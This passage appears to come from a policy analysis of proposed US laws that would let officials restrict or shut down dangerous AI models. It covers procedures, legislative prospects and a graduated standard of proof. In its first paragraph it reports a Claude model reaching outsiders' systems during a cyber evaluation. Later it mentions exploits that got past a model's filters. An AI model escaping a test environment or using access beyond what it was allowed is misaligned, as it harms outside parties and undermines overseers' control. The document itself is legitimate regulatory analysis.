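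The exception for testing also looks too broad, or at least too vague. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a Claude model reaching other people's systems during a cyber evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that an escape ends the test, while the company could reply that the whole episode took place within structured testing. An incident that harms outsiders should surely count either way.

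The bill's procedures are weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act. The secretary doesn't have to give the company any evidence or hold a hearing before imposing a shutdown. The company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and if the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition fails automatically. The company can then go straight to the D.C. Circuit, possibly weeks earlier than under Obernolte's bill. The shutdown order has no end date, and the only explicit limit on its severity is that it must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

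### Where the two bills stand

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up Obernolte's bill in September. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau and colleagues.

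Any bill that has not passed by the end of this Congress lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. They will still be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster.

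They might also face a veto. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that President Trump remained opposed to regulation, and Obernolte's bill would limit the president's own powers. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than the Democrats have. Any such law will therefore need considerable Republican support.

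### Should longer and broader orders need stronger proof?

Obernolte's bill requires more paperwork as an order continues, but it does not clearly require more proof. A provisional order needs adequate evidence if the developer asks for a hearing. A final order needs a written finding that survives lenient review, and each renewal needs another. An order renewed four times could last up to 495 days, with each renewal held to the same legal standard as the first final order. A graduated standard would require more proof as an order became longer or broader.

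The cost formula gives one reason to do this. Suppose an order against Heron costs $50 million a week, and attackers would cause $1 billion of damage a week if the danger is real. In the first week the order stops all of the damage, so the threshold is a 5% probability that the danger is real. By the twentieth week anyone can download a model that is nearly as good, and the order stops only a tenth of the damage. The threshold is then 50 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000), or 50%, so evidence that justified the order in the first week may no longer be enough.

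It is also reasonable to expect officials to learn more over time. Suppose ten of every 200 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. It will correctly flag nine models and wrongly flag 19, so only 32% of flagged models will be dangerous. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags a model, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to 81%. A flag from one test would be enough for the first week's order, but the twentieth week's order would take flags from both. Nobody knows the real error rates, and a second test that reused the first one's tasks would add much less.

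A graduated standard for a hosted model might look like this:

| Order | Proof required | What this could mean for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Give testers a version with the safeguards off | Reasonable suspicion | One credible report of a bypass |
| Repair the filters or pause one type of request, for up to 45 days | A reasonable belief, with written reasons | The three exploits that got past the public version's filters |
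| Cut off a class of users, for up to 90 days | A preponderance of the evidence on the whole case | A repeated test, a clear lead over the rival, and evidence that these users are the danger |
| Withdraw the model, or extend any restriction beyond six months | Clear and convincing evidence, before a judge | The same with less doubt, plus proof that no milder order would work |

Such a scale would make early action easier to defend. An official who can order a repair on modest evidence has less reason to exaggerate test results to justify a recall. Government contracting already works similarly, requiring more proof to exclude a contractor for a long period than for a short one.

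A restriction's length is a poor measure of its severity, though. The 18-day order in June took two models away from everyone, which probably did more harm than a year-long ban on writing exploits for strangers would have. New models also appear so often that 45 days can be a large part of a model's commercial life. The scale should therefore depend mainly on how many people lose access and what they lose, and only secondarily on duration.

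The top of the scale may also be too hard to reach. To be 50% sure of all four links, an official has to be about 84% sure of each, given the ones before it. To be 73% sure, the average figure judges gave for clear and convincing evidence, the official would have to be about 92% sure of each. Capability tests provide almost no evidence about whether a restriction would work, so a government might never be able to withdraw a model, even one that had a 30% chance of enabling a pandemic, where the formula would favour withdrawal. Congress could allow a lower standard for extreme harms, but officials would then have a reason to describe every harm as extreme, so an independent panel should first have to agree on the size of the harm.

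The government should be able to extend a hold on publishing a model's weights on weaker evidence than it would need to recall a hosted model for the same time, so long as the developer can keep selling access through its own servers. A 45-day hold on a hosted model can end with little lasting damage. Publishing weights is irreversible, and a hold only postpones it, so weights that are dangerous when the hold begins will probably still be dangerous when it ends.

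Even judges disagree widely about what "reasonable suspicion" means, so a statute could add concrete minimums. For example, it could require a written test report before any order, or a comparison with the best downloadable model before any order longer than 45 days.

The burden of proof can be split. The government should have to prove its case for a restriction, because it wants to take something away. But only the developer has the usage logs, the filter designs and the version of the model without safeguards. If it refuses to share them, an official has to guess how often attackers get past the safeguards. The hearing officer could then assume that the missing logs would have supported the government on that one question, while still requiring the government to prove that Heron adds to what its rivals can do and that the order would help.
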